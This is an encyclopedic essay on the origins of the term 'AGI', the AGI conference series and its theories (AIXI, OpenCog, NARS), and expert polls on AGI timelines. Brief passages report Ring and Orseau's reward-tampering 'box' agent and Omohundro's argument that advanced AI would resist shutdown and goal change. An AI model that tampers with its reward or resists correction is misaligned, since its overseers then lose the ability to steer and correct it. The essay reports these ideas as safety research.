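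Other accounts of who coined the term differ. 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* credits Legg alone, and in a later interview Goertzel gave Peter Voss, of the 1997 Extro panel, a share of the credit. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) writes that he "first coined" the term himself. His 2011 account deserves more trust because he wrote it nearer the time, before there was much to gain from claiming the term, and in it he gave the credit away, answering the question of whether he had invented it with "not quite!" Accounts also differ on the date of the book. Goertzel remembers 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007, the year in the book's copyright notice.

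In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin included their own system, the Novamente AI Engine, among the projects described, so the title was also a label for what their company was selling. Goertzel liked the title's echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever IQ tests have in common. He admitted that "general" is a problem, because no real system is good at everything.

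By 2010 the people who had at first ignored the term "AGI" were using it. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight 2010* advertised a conference on the "Synergy of Molecular Manufacturing and AGI".

Legg continued to use the term at DeepMind, which he co-founded that year. The company's website later described its long-term aim as solving intelligence by developing more general systems, "known as artificial general intelligence".

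OpenAI was slower to adopt the term AGI. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory that would create "the first general AI", but the public announcement that December referred to "digital intelligence". OpenAI did not define its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity until its charter of April 2018, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goertzel and Legg had been thinking of breadth and the ability to learn, whereas OpenAI's definition is based on output, which is easier for an investor to price.

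The term "AGI" has since become a kind of slogan. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted by Mind Matters. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, his introductory page on the field, Wang complains that many people, influenced by the media and large companies, equate AGI with large language models and don't know that other approaches exist.

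### AIXI, an ideal agent

Marcus Hutter, a German physicist turned computer scientist, developed the most precise of these other approaches in Lugano, where Legg was his doctoral student. Hutter asked what a perfectly intelligent agent would do with unlimited computing power. He published his answer, called AIXI, in 2000 and expanded it into a book in 2005.

After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward. Its goal is to maximize total reward, but it starts without knowing how the world works. At every step, AIXI considers all the computer programs that would have produced exactly what it has seen so far. It weights each by 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. It uses the weighted programs to predict the results of every possible sequence of actions, up to some horizon, and takes the first action of the sequence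 with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose a light has gone on and off alternately for twenty steps. The hypotheses "alternate forever" and "alternate for twenty steps and then stay dark" both fit these observations. If the second takes ten more bits to write down, AIXI gives it 1/1,024 of the weight of the first and uses those weights to choose its actions. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff gave mathematical form to the very old principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. The organisers dedicated the 2010 conference to his memory.

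Nobody can build AIXI, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Hutter also described a version limited to programs up to a fixed length and running time, but the work per step doubles with each extra bit of allowed length. At 100 bits, which is very short for a program, there are about 10³⁰ candidates.

Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published a practical approximation in 2011. They used a manageable family of prediction models instead of all programs, and sampled possible futures at random instead of searching them all. Without being told the rules, their agent learned noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. The idea could work in small environments, but nobody has scaled it to large ones.

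AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on, as a player does with a board game. A real machine is part of its world, so it can be damaged and can tamper with itself. At the 2011 conference, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent that could put a box of its own design between itself and the world, and so choose what it saw. An agent designed only to maximize reward would use the box to show itself the maximum reward and ignore everything else. AI safety researchers still worry about this failure in systems that learn from reward.

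### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the volume that came out of the Bethesda workshop. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they condensed them into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every computable environment μ

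Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. V(μ, π) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An agent's intelligence is its average success across all possible environments, with simpler ones (those with a smaller K) weighted more heavily.

The measure favours breadth. In a toy case with three environments, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 8 bits long, a specialist that scores 1 in the third and 0 in the others gets 1/256, or about 0.004. A generalist that scores 0.5 in each gets 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/32 + 1/256), or about 0.08, which is about twenty times as much. A chess program that can do nothing else would score badly for the same reason.

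AIXI, Hutter's agent, gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same weighted sum. Neither the score nor AIXI is computable, though Legg and Veness later estimated the score by sampling environments.

A more damaging difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. For many purposes this makes little difference, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that with an awkward enough choice of language, AIXI behaves terribly and a trivial agent scores close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. It speaks well of the research that Hutter, who invented the theory, helped publish this result. In practice a sensible language would probably give sensible rankings, but the formula doesn't specify which languages are sensible.

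François Chollet, a later speaker at the conference, disputed the definition of intelligence in 2019. He argued that enough training data can make a system skilled at any task, so intelligence should mean how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His test of unfamiliar visual puzzles became the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which labs now cite when they launch a model.

### OpenCog and other hybrids

Most conference attendees were trying to build systems that would run on existing computers. In 2008 Goertzel released his project, OpenCog, as open-source software based on Novamente's code. OpenCog is better understood as several older AI methods working on one shared memory, although Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) quotes its claim to rest on "a sophisticated mathematical theory of general intelligence".

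The memory is a large network in which nodes represent things and ideas, and links represent relations between them. Each item has one number for how true it seems and another for how much evidence supports it. One process draws logical conclusions from uncertain statements. Another writes small programs, changes them at random, and keeps the ones that work best. A third allocates limited attention so that the system spends its time on the parts of the network that have recently been useful.

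Goertzel's central idea, which he calls cognitive synergy, is that each process helps the others when they get stuck. If a household robot has to fetch a drink, for example, logic alone would have too many possible plans to consider, but attention can narrow them to those involving objects in the kitchen. If no rule covers how to grip a particular cup, the program-writing process can find a grip by trial and error.

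He has also argued that synergy makes partial progress hard to measure, since a system with half of its parts may perform far less than half as well as the whole. That could be true, but it would also excuse any disappointing result, and it gave funders no way to judge progress. By contrast, at companies that trained neural networks, each larger network did visibly better than the last, which made the next one easier to fund.

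Goertzel blamed slow progress on lack of funding and on computers badly suited to the job. In December 2017, SingularityNET, a company he founded to run AI services on a blockchain, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. The company now supports Hyperon, a rewritten version of OpenCog. Lack of funding is therefore a weaker excuse than it was, though $36 million is far less than Google spent on DeepMind.

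Wang's system, NARS, starts from the opposite assumption to Hutter's. Wang defines intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources, so an agent with unlimited computing power is irrelevant to his theory. NARS attaches to each belief a confidence of n/(n + 1), where n is the number of relevant observations. One black raven gives the belief that ravens are black a confidence of 0.5, and nine give it 0.9. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief. Hutter and Wang could belong to the same society because they agreed on the goal, but hardly any result would have supported both their approaches.

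### What the series changed

The systems that now lead the field owe little to these designs. They descend from the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. Their paper has forty references, none of them to the AGI proceedings. The AGI organisers were open to neural networks. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, spoke in 2010, and Yoshua Bengio spoke on deep learning in 2014, but both were visitors who had made their names elsewhere.

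The influence of Hutter and Legg is easier to document. In 2015 DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on its program that learned to play 49 Atari games. The paper described a single algorithm for many tasks as a central goal of general artificial intelligence, and cited Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper, *Universal Intelligence*. Legg and Veness co-wrote the DeepMind paper. But *Universal Intelligence* appeared in a philosophy journal, and Legg had been Hutter's student before the conference series began, so the link would have existed without the conference.

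Several contributors to the proceedings later worked at the leading companies:

- Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019, and Orseau also worked there.
- Tom Everitt, who published with Hutter on reward tampering at the 2016 conference, went to DeepMind to work on safety.
- Leike, co-author of a 2015 conference paper on how to define happiness for a learning agent, went to DeepMind, then co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, and moved to Anthropic in 2024.
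- Moshe Looks, who had developed OpenCog's program-writing method, was at Google by 2011, when he and Peter Norvig opened the conference there.

Most of these people came from Hutter's research group, and a doctorate with Hutter explains their jobs better than a conference paper does. The companies also hired several of them to study the risks of general systems, and much less often to build systems like OpenCog.

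Outside the AGI community, the proceedings were read most for their papers on the danger of AGI. At the first conference, in 2008, Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", in which he argued that a sufficiently advanced machine with almost any goal would want to protect itself, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goal, because all of these would help it achieve that goal. A chess-playing robot, for example, would resist being switched off because it cannot win games while it is off. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*, the book that Altman recommended in 2015. Omohundro had already spoken at the 2007 Singularity Summit, and Bostrom would probably have met the argument anyway, but the conference published it in a form that could be cited. MIRI also published some of its work on self-referring machines in the 2014 and 2015 proceedings.

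The term "artificial general intelligence" was in a book title before the workshop, and Legg, who had suggested it, could have taken it to DeepMind without a conference. The yearly meeting and its Springer volumes probably helped make AGI look like the name of a field when "strong AI" and "human-level AI" were competing terms. OpenAI would very likely have had the same goal if another name had won.

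### AGI-26

The nineteenth conference met at San Francisco State University from 27 July 2026. The AGI Society's call for papers, *AGI-26*, describes the series as the only major one devoted wholly to building systems with general intelligence "at the human level and ultimately beyond". Most announcements give 30 July as the last day, but the AGI Society's brochure, *The 19th Annual World Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives 31 July.

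In May the AGI Society (2026) named its speakers, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the biologist Michael Levin, Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone. Two months later The AI Collective (2026), a network of AI developers and founders that had become a conference partner, published a speaker list that included Marco Pavone of NVIDIA and Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Marcus was not on the new list, though the announcement mentioned his case for symbolic reasoning.

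The themes were the theory of AGI, ways to get from narrow systems to general ones, and the social and ethical consequences. The programme had sessions on combining neural networks with symbolic logic, early working systems, and active inference, Friston's theory that brains act to reduce surprise.

Four prizes totalled $3,500, the same as in 2025. The Kurzweil Prize for the best AGI idea was worth $1,250, the society's prize for progress towards AGI and Springer's prize for the best paper were worth $1,000 each, and the Hyperon Prize for a student paper was worth $250.

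The organisers held an investor day on 30 July alongside the technical sessions, but did not name any investors or sums beforehand. Goertzel said in the AI Collective's announcement that the push towards AGI was "emerging from the niche research world" and drawing resources from a much broader community. That was true of AGI in general, but most of the resources were going to companies whose method he thought insufficient.

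The size of the conference is uncertain. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* claims more than 500 participants a year, in person and online, while the society's announcement in May gave a total of "over 1,000" since 2008. Both figures could be accurate, but a society with 500 participants a year would normally report a much larger total.

In the same May announcement, Goertzel claimed that "serious AGI researchers" know that making language models bigger will not be enough to reach full human-level AGI. He still expected breakthroughs soon, and Shapira's interview gives his date for AGI as 2029, the year Kurzweil chose in 1999. He offered no argument in the announcement, and his claim about researchers is true by definition if those who disagree don't count as serious.

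Five weeks after the conference, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". On 10 September, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and compared the model's results with tests researchers had proposed over the years.

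Astra did very well on some of these tests. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar small worlds without instructions, it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that the best model scored below 1 per cent when the test came out. Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems. It was much weaker on AutomationBench (41.4 per cent) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9 per cent). The foundation warns that a perfect score on its test would not prove AGI.

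These results count against the view that language models would stall on unfamiliar problems. They are weaker evidence against Goertzel's exact claim, because Astra's makers did more than enlarge a network. Software around the model that preserved its reasoning between requests raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points, to 99.9 per cent. Goertzel could call that one of the "research advances" he thought necessary. But it came from OpenAI's engineers, and if every improvement other than a larger network counts as a research advance, no result could show him to be wrong.

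Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a test that is harder to reinterpret afterwards. They listed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality.

Goertzel had made a bolder forecast in January, that AI might make progress in 2026 on one of the Clay Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions of which one has been solved. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for one of the unsolved problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society noted that an unreleased model had produced the proof, that Astra had only helped to formalise and check it, and that it still needed independent scrutiny. If the proof holds up, Goertzel will have been right about the mathematics, although OpenAI was not using his methods.

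## Polls taken at conferences and what they measure

At the second AGI conference, in Arlington in March 2009, Goertzel and two colleagues asked 21 participants when machines would match people. This was one of five polls that researchers took of conference audiences between 2006 and 2018. In most of them, each person named the years by which they saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of some milestone, and the pollsters reported the median, or middle, answer. These dates partly measure what people in the field knew, but they also depend on who attended and how the pollsters described the milestone.

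### Five polls

The first poll took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College on the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. The audience, which included every surviving participant of that workshop, voted with wireless handsets. The organisers never published the votes, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained them and printed some in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

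In January 2011 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg polled attendees of a winter conference on machine intelligence at Oxford. Müller and Bostrom then emailed a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011, and another had attended the AGI meetings that he and Bostrom hosted at Oxford in December 2012. The other two were members of the Greek association for AI and the hundred most-cited living AI researchers.

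Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) describe the last of the five polls in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at random at two large mainstream conferences in Stockholm, ICML and IJCAI, and at HLAI, a joint meeting on human-level AI in Prague that included that year's AGI conference.

| Poll | Replies | Response rate | What machines would have to do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
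|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Unknown | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 | – |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Unknown | Pass a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford winter conference, 2011 | 35 | 41% | Reach human level | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Thessaloniki attendees, 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
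| AGI attendees, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | Same | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 26 of 250 | 10% | Same | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited researchers, 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% | Same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| ICML, IJCAI and HLAI, 2018 | 164 of 406 | 40% | One system does 90% of paid human tasks | 2033 | 2051 | 2078 |
| ICML, IJCAI and HLAI, 2018 | Same | Same | One system does 99% of paid human tasks | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

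The 2018 dates are the date of the poll plus the median waiting times. AI Impacts lists 2046, 2074 and 2117 for the stricter wording because it uses the paper's other method of combining the answers.

A poll at AI@50 asked when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", which is a very high bar. Of the 123 voters, only 23 chose a date within fifty years, while 50 (41 per cent) chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". On the same day, only 14 per cent thought that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, so many of those who voted "never" in the first poll were probably objecting to the word "every".

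Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have linked the questionnaire with a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", defined by its ability to do "most" professions, though they later wished they had specified "most" more exactly. Such details made a large difference in the 2018 poll, where the same people, in one sitting, expected a system that can do 99 per cent of paid tasks about 17 years later than one that can do 90 per cent.

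### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 11 of the 21 people who answered the poll at Arlington were academics, six of them doctoral students. Eight did research at independent AI organisations, information technology organisations or large companies. The other two were an administrator at a nonprofit and a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research at the time. The respondents filled in a paper form that was not anonymous, and 18 of them later answered follow-up questions by email. According to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, the team adapted the form from earlier studies of expert judgement.

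The form listed four milestones. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would do as well as a nine-year-old on school tests by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040, and do Nobel-quality science by 2045. Everyone agreed that the fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence, would come last or at the same time as another.

Respondents disagreed about the order of the other three milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine must hide its superior abilities to pass the test. Another noted that it would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third predicted, nearly correctly, that better language processing would let a machine pass the school test first, even though nobody had built one as intelligent as a child.

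The Turing test was the least clear of the milestones. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that when participants asked which version to consider, the researchers told them to assume an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might trick a judge for five minutes. Those who did not ask may have had either the five-minute or the hour-long version in mind.

Most respondents favoured designs that combine several approaches rather than rely on one technique. Probability theory was the most popular single technique, but only a few people supported it. A few others were confident that robotics was the right approach, and the rest thought robots were unnecessary.

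The researchers also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. The estimates varied widely, and four respondents put the chance above 60 per cent in all three scenarios. Some respondents worried about the machine itself, and others about the people who would control it. One thought that within thirty years computers could do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour".

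Goertzel and his colleagues thought their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls, AI@50 and Bruce Klein's 2007 online poll, which drew 888 replies. But at AI@50, 82 per cent answered "more than 50 years" or "never", which is hard to reconcile with a median in the 2040s. Klein's poll does agree, but he was then working with the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, and people who answer an online question about superhuman AI are probably already interested in it.

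The journal article *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) concludes that people should take the possibility of human-level AI in the near term seriously. Twenty-one informed people are enough to support that modest conclusion, but too few to support a predicted date.

### What the respondents thought about money

The researchers also asked how much sooner the milestones would arrive if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Most respondents thought the money would make little difference and moved their dates by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some forms gave the figure as $1 billion, so not all respondents were answering the same question.

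Many respondents thought progress required theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Several thought large-scale funding would slow the field, because "many scholars would focus on making money and administration". One expected such funding to corrupt the field and suppress dissent. Some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, a large programme that followed a single approach and failed, and preferred modest sums for many groups.

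Goertzel and colleagues argued that the respondents' opinions were probably sincere, because they would gain most from extra funding. That is true of funding in general, but small grants for many approaches would have suited respondents with unfashionable designs, whereas the money for a crash programme would probably have gone to somebody else. Their advice was therefore not against their own interests.

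Later developments count heavily against them. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the latest findings of an international panel that reports every five years on the state of AI. The panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, which means building systems with ever more computing power and data, and calls the investment in AI infrastructure unprecedented in scale and speed. Much of that progress came from spending, most of it on scaling.

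The respondents were right in one respect, because the transformer, which was later scaled up with that money, came from a small team at Google and not from a crash programme. They may also have been right that their own designs would not benefit, since the money Goertzel later raised did not turn OpenCog into a leading system. The panel adds that scaling is now running into limits on data and computing power. Whether scaling alone leads to human-level AI is still unsettled.

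Later polls suggest that opinion changed, although the samples differ. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent, while neural networks got 40 per cent, faster hardware 37 per cent and large datasets 36 per cent. In 2018, 51 per cent of Gruetzemacher's respondents thought that unlimited computing power for all researchers would at least double the pace of progress. They had just seen a graph in which the computing power behind AI milestones doubled every 3.5 months, which may have encouraged some of them to give that answer.

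### Who expects it sooner

MIRI collected public forecasts of human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the forecasts made since 2000 by the forecaster's occupation. The date used for each forecast is the earliest year by which the person appeared to think human-level AI was more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives the number of forecasts in each group.

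| Group | Forecasts | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The figures for futurists and others mean little because each group had only six people. The sorting was also rough. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) says that a colleague sorted people using his knowledge of the field and some online searching, and may have labelled people futurists partly because they sounded confident. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and AI researchers is more reliable. About 85 per cent of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher.

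The 2018 poll is better evidence of such a gap, because everybody answered the same questions in the same summer. People at the Prague meeting expected every milestone sooner than people at the Stockholm conferences, and were more certain of their dates. After allowing for occupation, region and sex, the Prague group expected a system that can do 99 per cent of paid tasks in a little under half as many years as the Stockholm group, if the paper's logarithms are natural. But these factors and the conference attended together explained less than a tenth of the variation in that forecast, so people at the same conference still disagreed widely.

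Grace offers three explanations for the gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of the other groups. AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, as people usually are. They may be closer to the work and see something others have missed. Or optimists may be more likely to go into AGI research. She thought the shapes of the groups' curves might show which explanation was right, but all three fit the data about equally well.

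### How selection works, in numbers

An invented example shows how much selection can affect a conference poll even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that potential attendees' predicted dates for human-level AI are normally distributed, with a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 25 years. Only those who expect it before 2045 think the conference is worth the trip.

If μ is the mean of the population, σ its standard deviation and c the cut-off, the mean date among those who attend is

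μ − σ × φ(a) / Φ(a), where a = (c − μ) / σ

Φ(a) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a, and φ(a) is the height of the curve at a. Here a = (2045 − 2060) / 25 = −0.6. Φ(−0.6) is 0.274, so about 27 per cent attend, and φ(−0.6) is 0.333. The mean among attendees is therefore 2060 − 25 × 0.333 / 0.274, or about 2030.

Attendees polled at the conference would expect human-level AI thirty years sooner than the whole population does. They would also appear to agree with each other, because the standard deviation of their estimates is about 13 years, half that of the population. The poll would leave out the people who stayed at home, whose mean estimate is about 2071.

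The strict cut-off is unrealistic, because some sceptics come out of curiosity or to argue. If a person's chance of attending instead halves for every 25 years later that they expect human-level machine intelligence, the attendees' mean is about 2043, 17 years before the population's. A fairly mild preference can therefore produce a gap like the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, though this does not prove that selection caused that gap.

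A poll can show whether a conference changed minds only if the audience is asked both before and after the talks. The organisers of a public event at Harvard on the risks of AI did this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the audience's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some of the difference comes from the wording, the answer bands and the two years between the surveys, but most of it is probably due to who attended. The same kind of selection could affect answers about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, though this question didn't ask about that.

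### Evidence against the selection argument

People who attend a conference on general AI may simply know more about it. In one recent test, a group that expected human-level machine intelligence early made fairly good forecasts. The website AI Digest ran a survey in which people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. They were about right on benchmark scores, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as partly a way of tracking a worldview in which AI speeds up its own development, so the respondents, like conference attendees, were a selected group.

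Someone who correctly forecasts a year of benchmark results may still be wrong about the decade in which human-level AI arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no expert has a track record on that question. A commenter on the forum thread *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey* compared such polls to asking the Montgolfier brothers, who built the first balloons to carry people, when someone would land on the Moon.

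Some evidence also suggests that people who know little about AI may give early dates. The computer scientist Toby Walsh polled two groups of AI and robotics experts, whose median dates were 2065 and 2061. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that he also polled 548 readers of an online article about a program that had beaten professional poker players. The readers' median was 2039, close to that of the AGI attendees.

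Müller and Bostrom's survey paper gives a median date of 2040 for the AGI attendees and 2050 for the most-cited researchers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which takes its figures from Bostrom's 2014 book, gives 2040 for both groups. The survey is sometimes cited against the selection argument, since selection would seem to matter little if eminent researchers with no interest in AGI gave the same date as the attendees. But the book's figure for the most-cited researchers looks like a mistake, because their row is identical to the combined row for all four groups.

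The means of these two groups nearly agree, at 2073 for the AGI attendees and 2072 for the most-cited researchers. But a few dates centuries away strongly affect a mean. The standard deviations were 144 and 110 years, so with groups of this size, each mean could easily be off by 17 to 20 years. Their agreement to within a year is therefore mostly luck.

The two groups differed more about what would happen after machines matched humans than about when they would. The median AGI attendee saw a 90 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of matching them, compared with 50 per cent among the most-cited researchers. On average, the AGI attendees put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 per cent, and the most-cited researchers put it at 8 per cent. None of the most-cited researchers expected copying whole brains to contribute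 much to reaching high-level machine intelligence, while 46 per cent of the AGI attendees did. Conferences on AGI may therefore have selected people more for believing in an intelligence explosion than for when they expected human-level machines.

The results may also be skewed by who chose to reply. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65 per cent of the AGI attendees and 49 per cent of the Thessaloniki attendees, who knew the organisers, but from only 29 per cent of the most-cited researchers and 10 per cent of the Greek association. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, declined and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer. Three did, and the dates they predicted were not clearly later than the others'. The other 25 still refused and may have shared Dreyfus's view.

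The AGI attendees supplied 42 per cent of all replies, which pulled the combined median down to 2040, although the other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom summarised the result as "2040-50".

The Oxford poll of 2011 found no real differences between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics. With 35 people in the sample, it could have detected only large differences. More importantly, all of them had chosen to attend the same conference on machine intelligence. If the conference attracted people from every profession who expected human-level machine intelligence early, the professions would look alike in the poll even if they differed greatly elsewhere. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3, wrote in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) that the poll covered a self-selected group and proved nothing in particular. He added that people who answer such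 surveys seem to have a fairly similar picture of the future.

### The surveys of 2026

Organizers of the largest surveys now try to avoid the problem by inviting people from outside such conferences. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI venues four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from replies given in December 2024. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

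The sample is broad but selected. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received replies from 10 per cent of the recipients, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If these researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, the true median for the field would be earlier than the survey's.

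The wording of a question can shift forecasts by about as much as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, or more. When AI Impacts asked in the same survey when every occupation would be automatable, the date was 2098. That was 56 years later than the date for a machine that can do every task, although such a machine should be able to do every job. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and could not explain it. They also found that people put even odds of human-level AI 17 years away when given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when given years and asked for probabilities.

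The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel in April and May 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would occur if it does. The researchers defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance, with 2050 as the middle year if it happens. Superforecasters, who have done very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80 per cent, with 2047 as the middle year.

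The experts' estimate of a 50 per cent chance by 2050 assumes that human-level machine intelligence will arrive this century. They give a 20 per cent chance that it won't, so their overall chance of arrival by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. That chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the calculation combines medians from different questions.

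The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have underestimated AI progress before. They expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14 per cent in 2026, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the spring survey they predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in early May, before the survey closed.

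*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a report by the Romanian technology site Playtech, covers an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said such a system already exists, and another 24 per cent expected one within two years. Yet 52 per cent thought reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the definition is looser than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which explains some of the difference between answers of "now" and "2050".

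### How the early forecasts look now

Several of the AGI-09 forecasts look too late. Language models were able to pass a nine-year-old's school tests years before 2030. The median forecast of 2040 for the Turing test also looks too late if the test is an ordinary conversation, though an expert who knows the models' weaknesses and has an hour to question them would be harder to fool. The expectation that $100 billion a year in funding would change little was wrong, at least for the kind of system that now leads the field.

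Other forecasts were too early. Six people at AI@50 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by 2016. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and some of them expected human-level machines within twenty years. Mainstream researchers have also forecast particular tasks too early. Between AI Impacts' first survey in 2016 and its later ones, the expected dates for 15 of 18 tasks moved later, even though the expected date for human-level AI moved earlier.

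The dates by which respondents saw a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence are harder to judge. Müller and Bostrom's four groups put them between 2020 and 2024, and few people would say that machines could do most professions as well as a typical person by then. But an event with a 10 per cent chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so these forecasts could have been sensible.

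The 2018 poll will be easier to check. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI systems would collectively be able to do half of the tasks people are paid to do. Checking this would still require counting those tasks.

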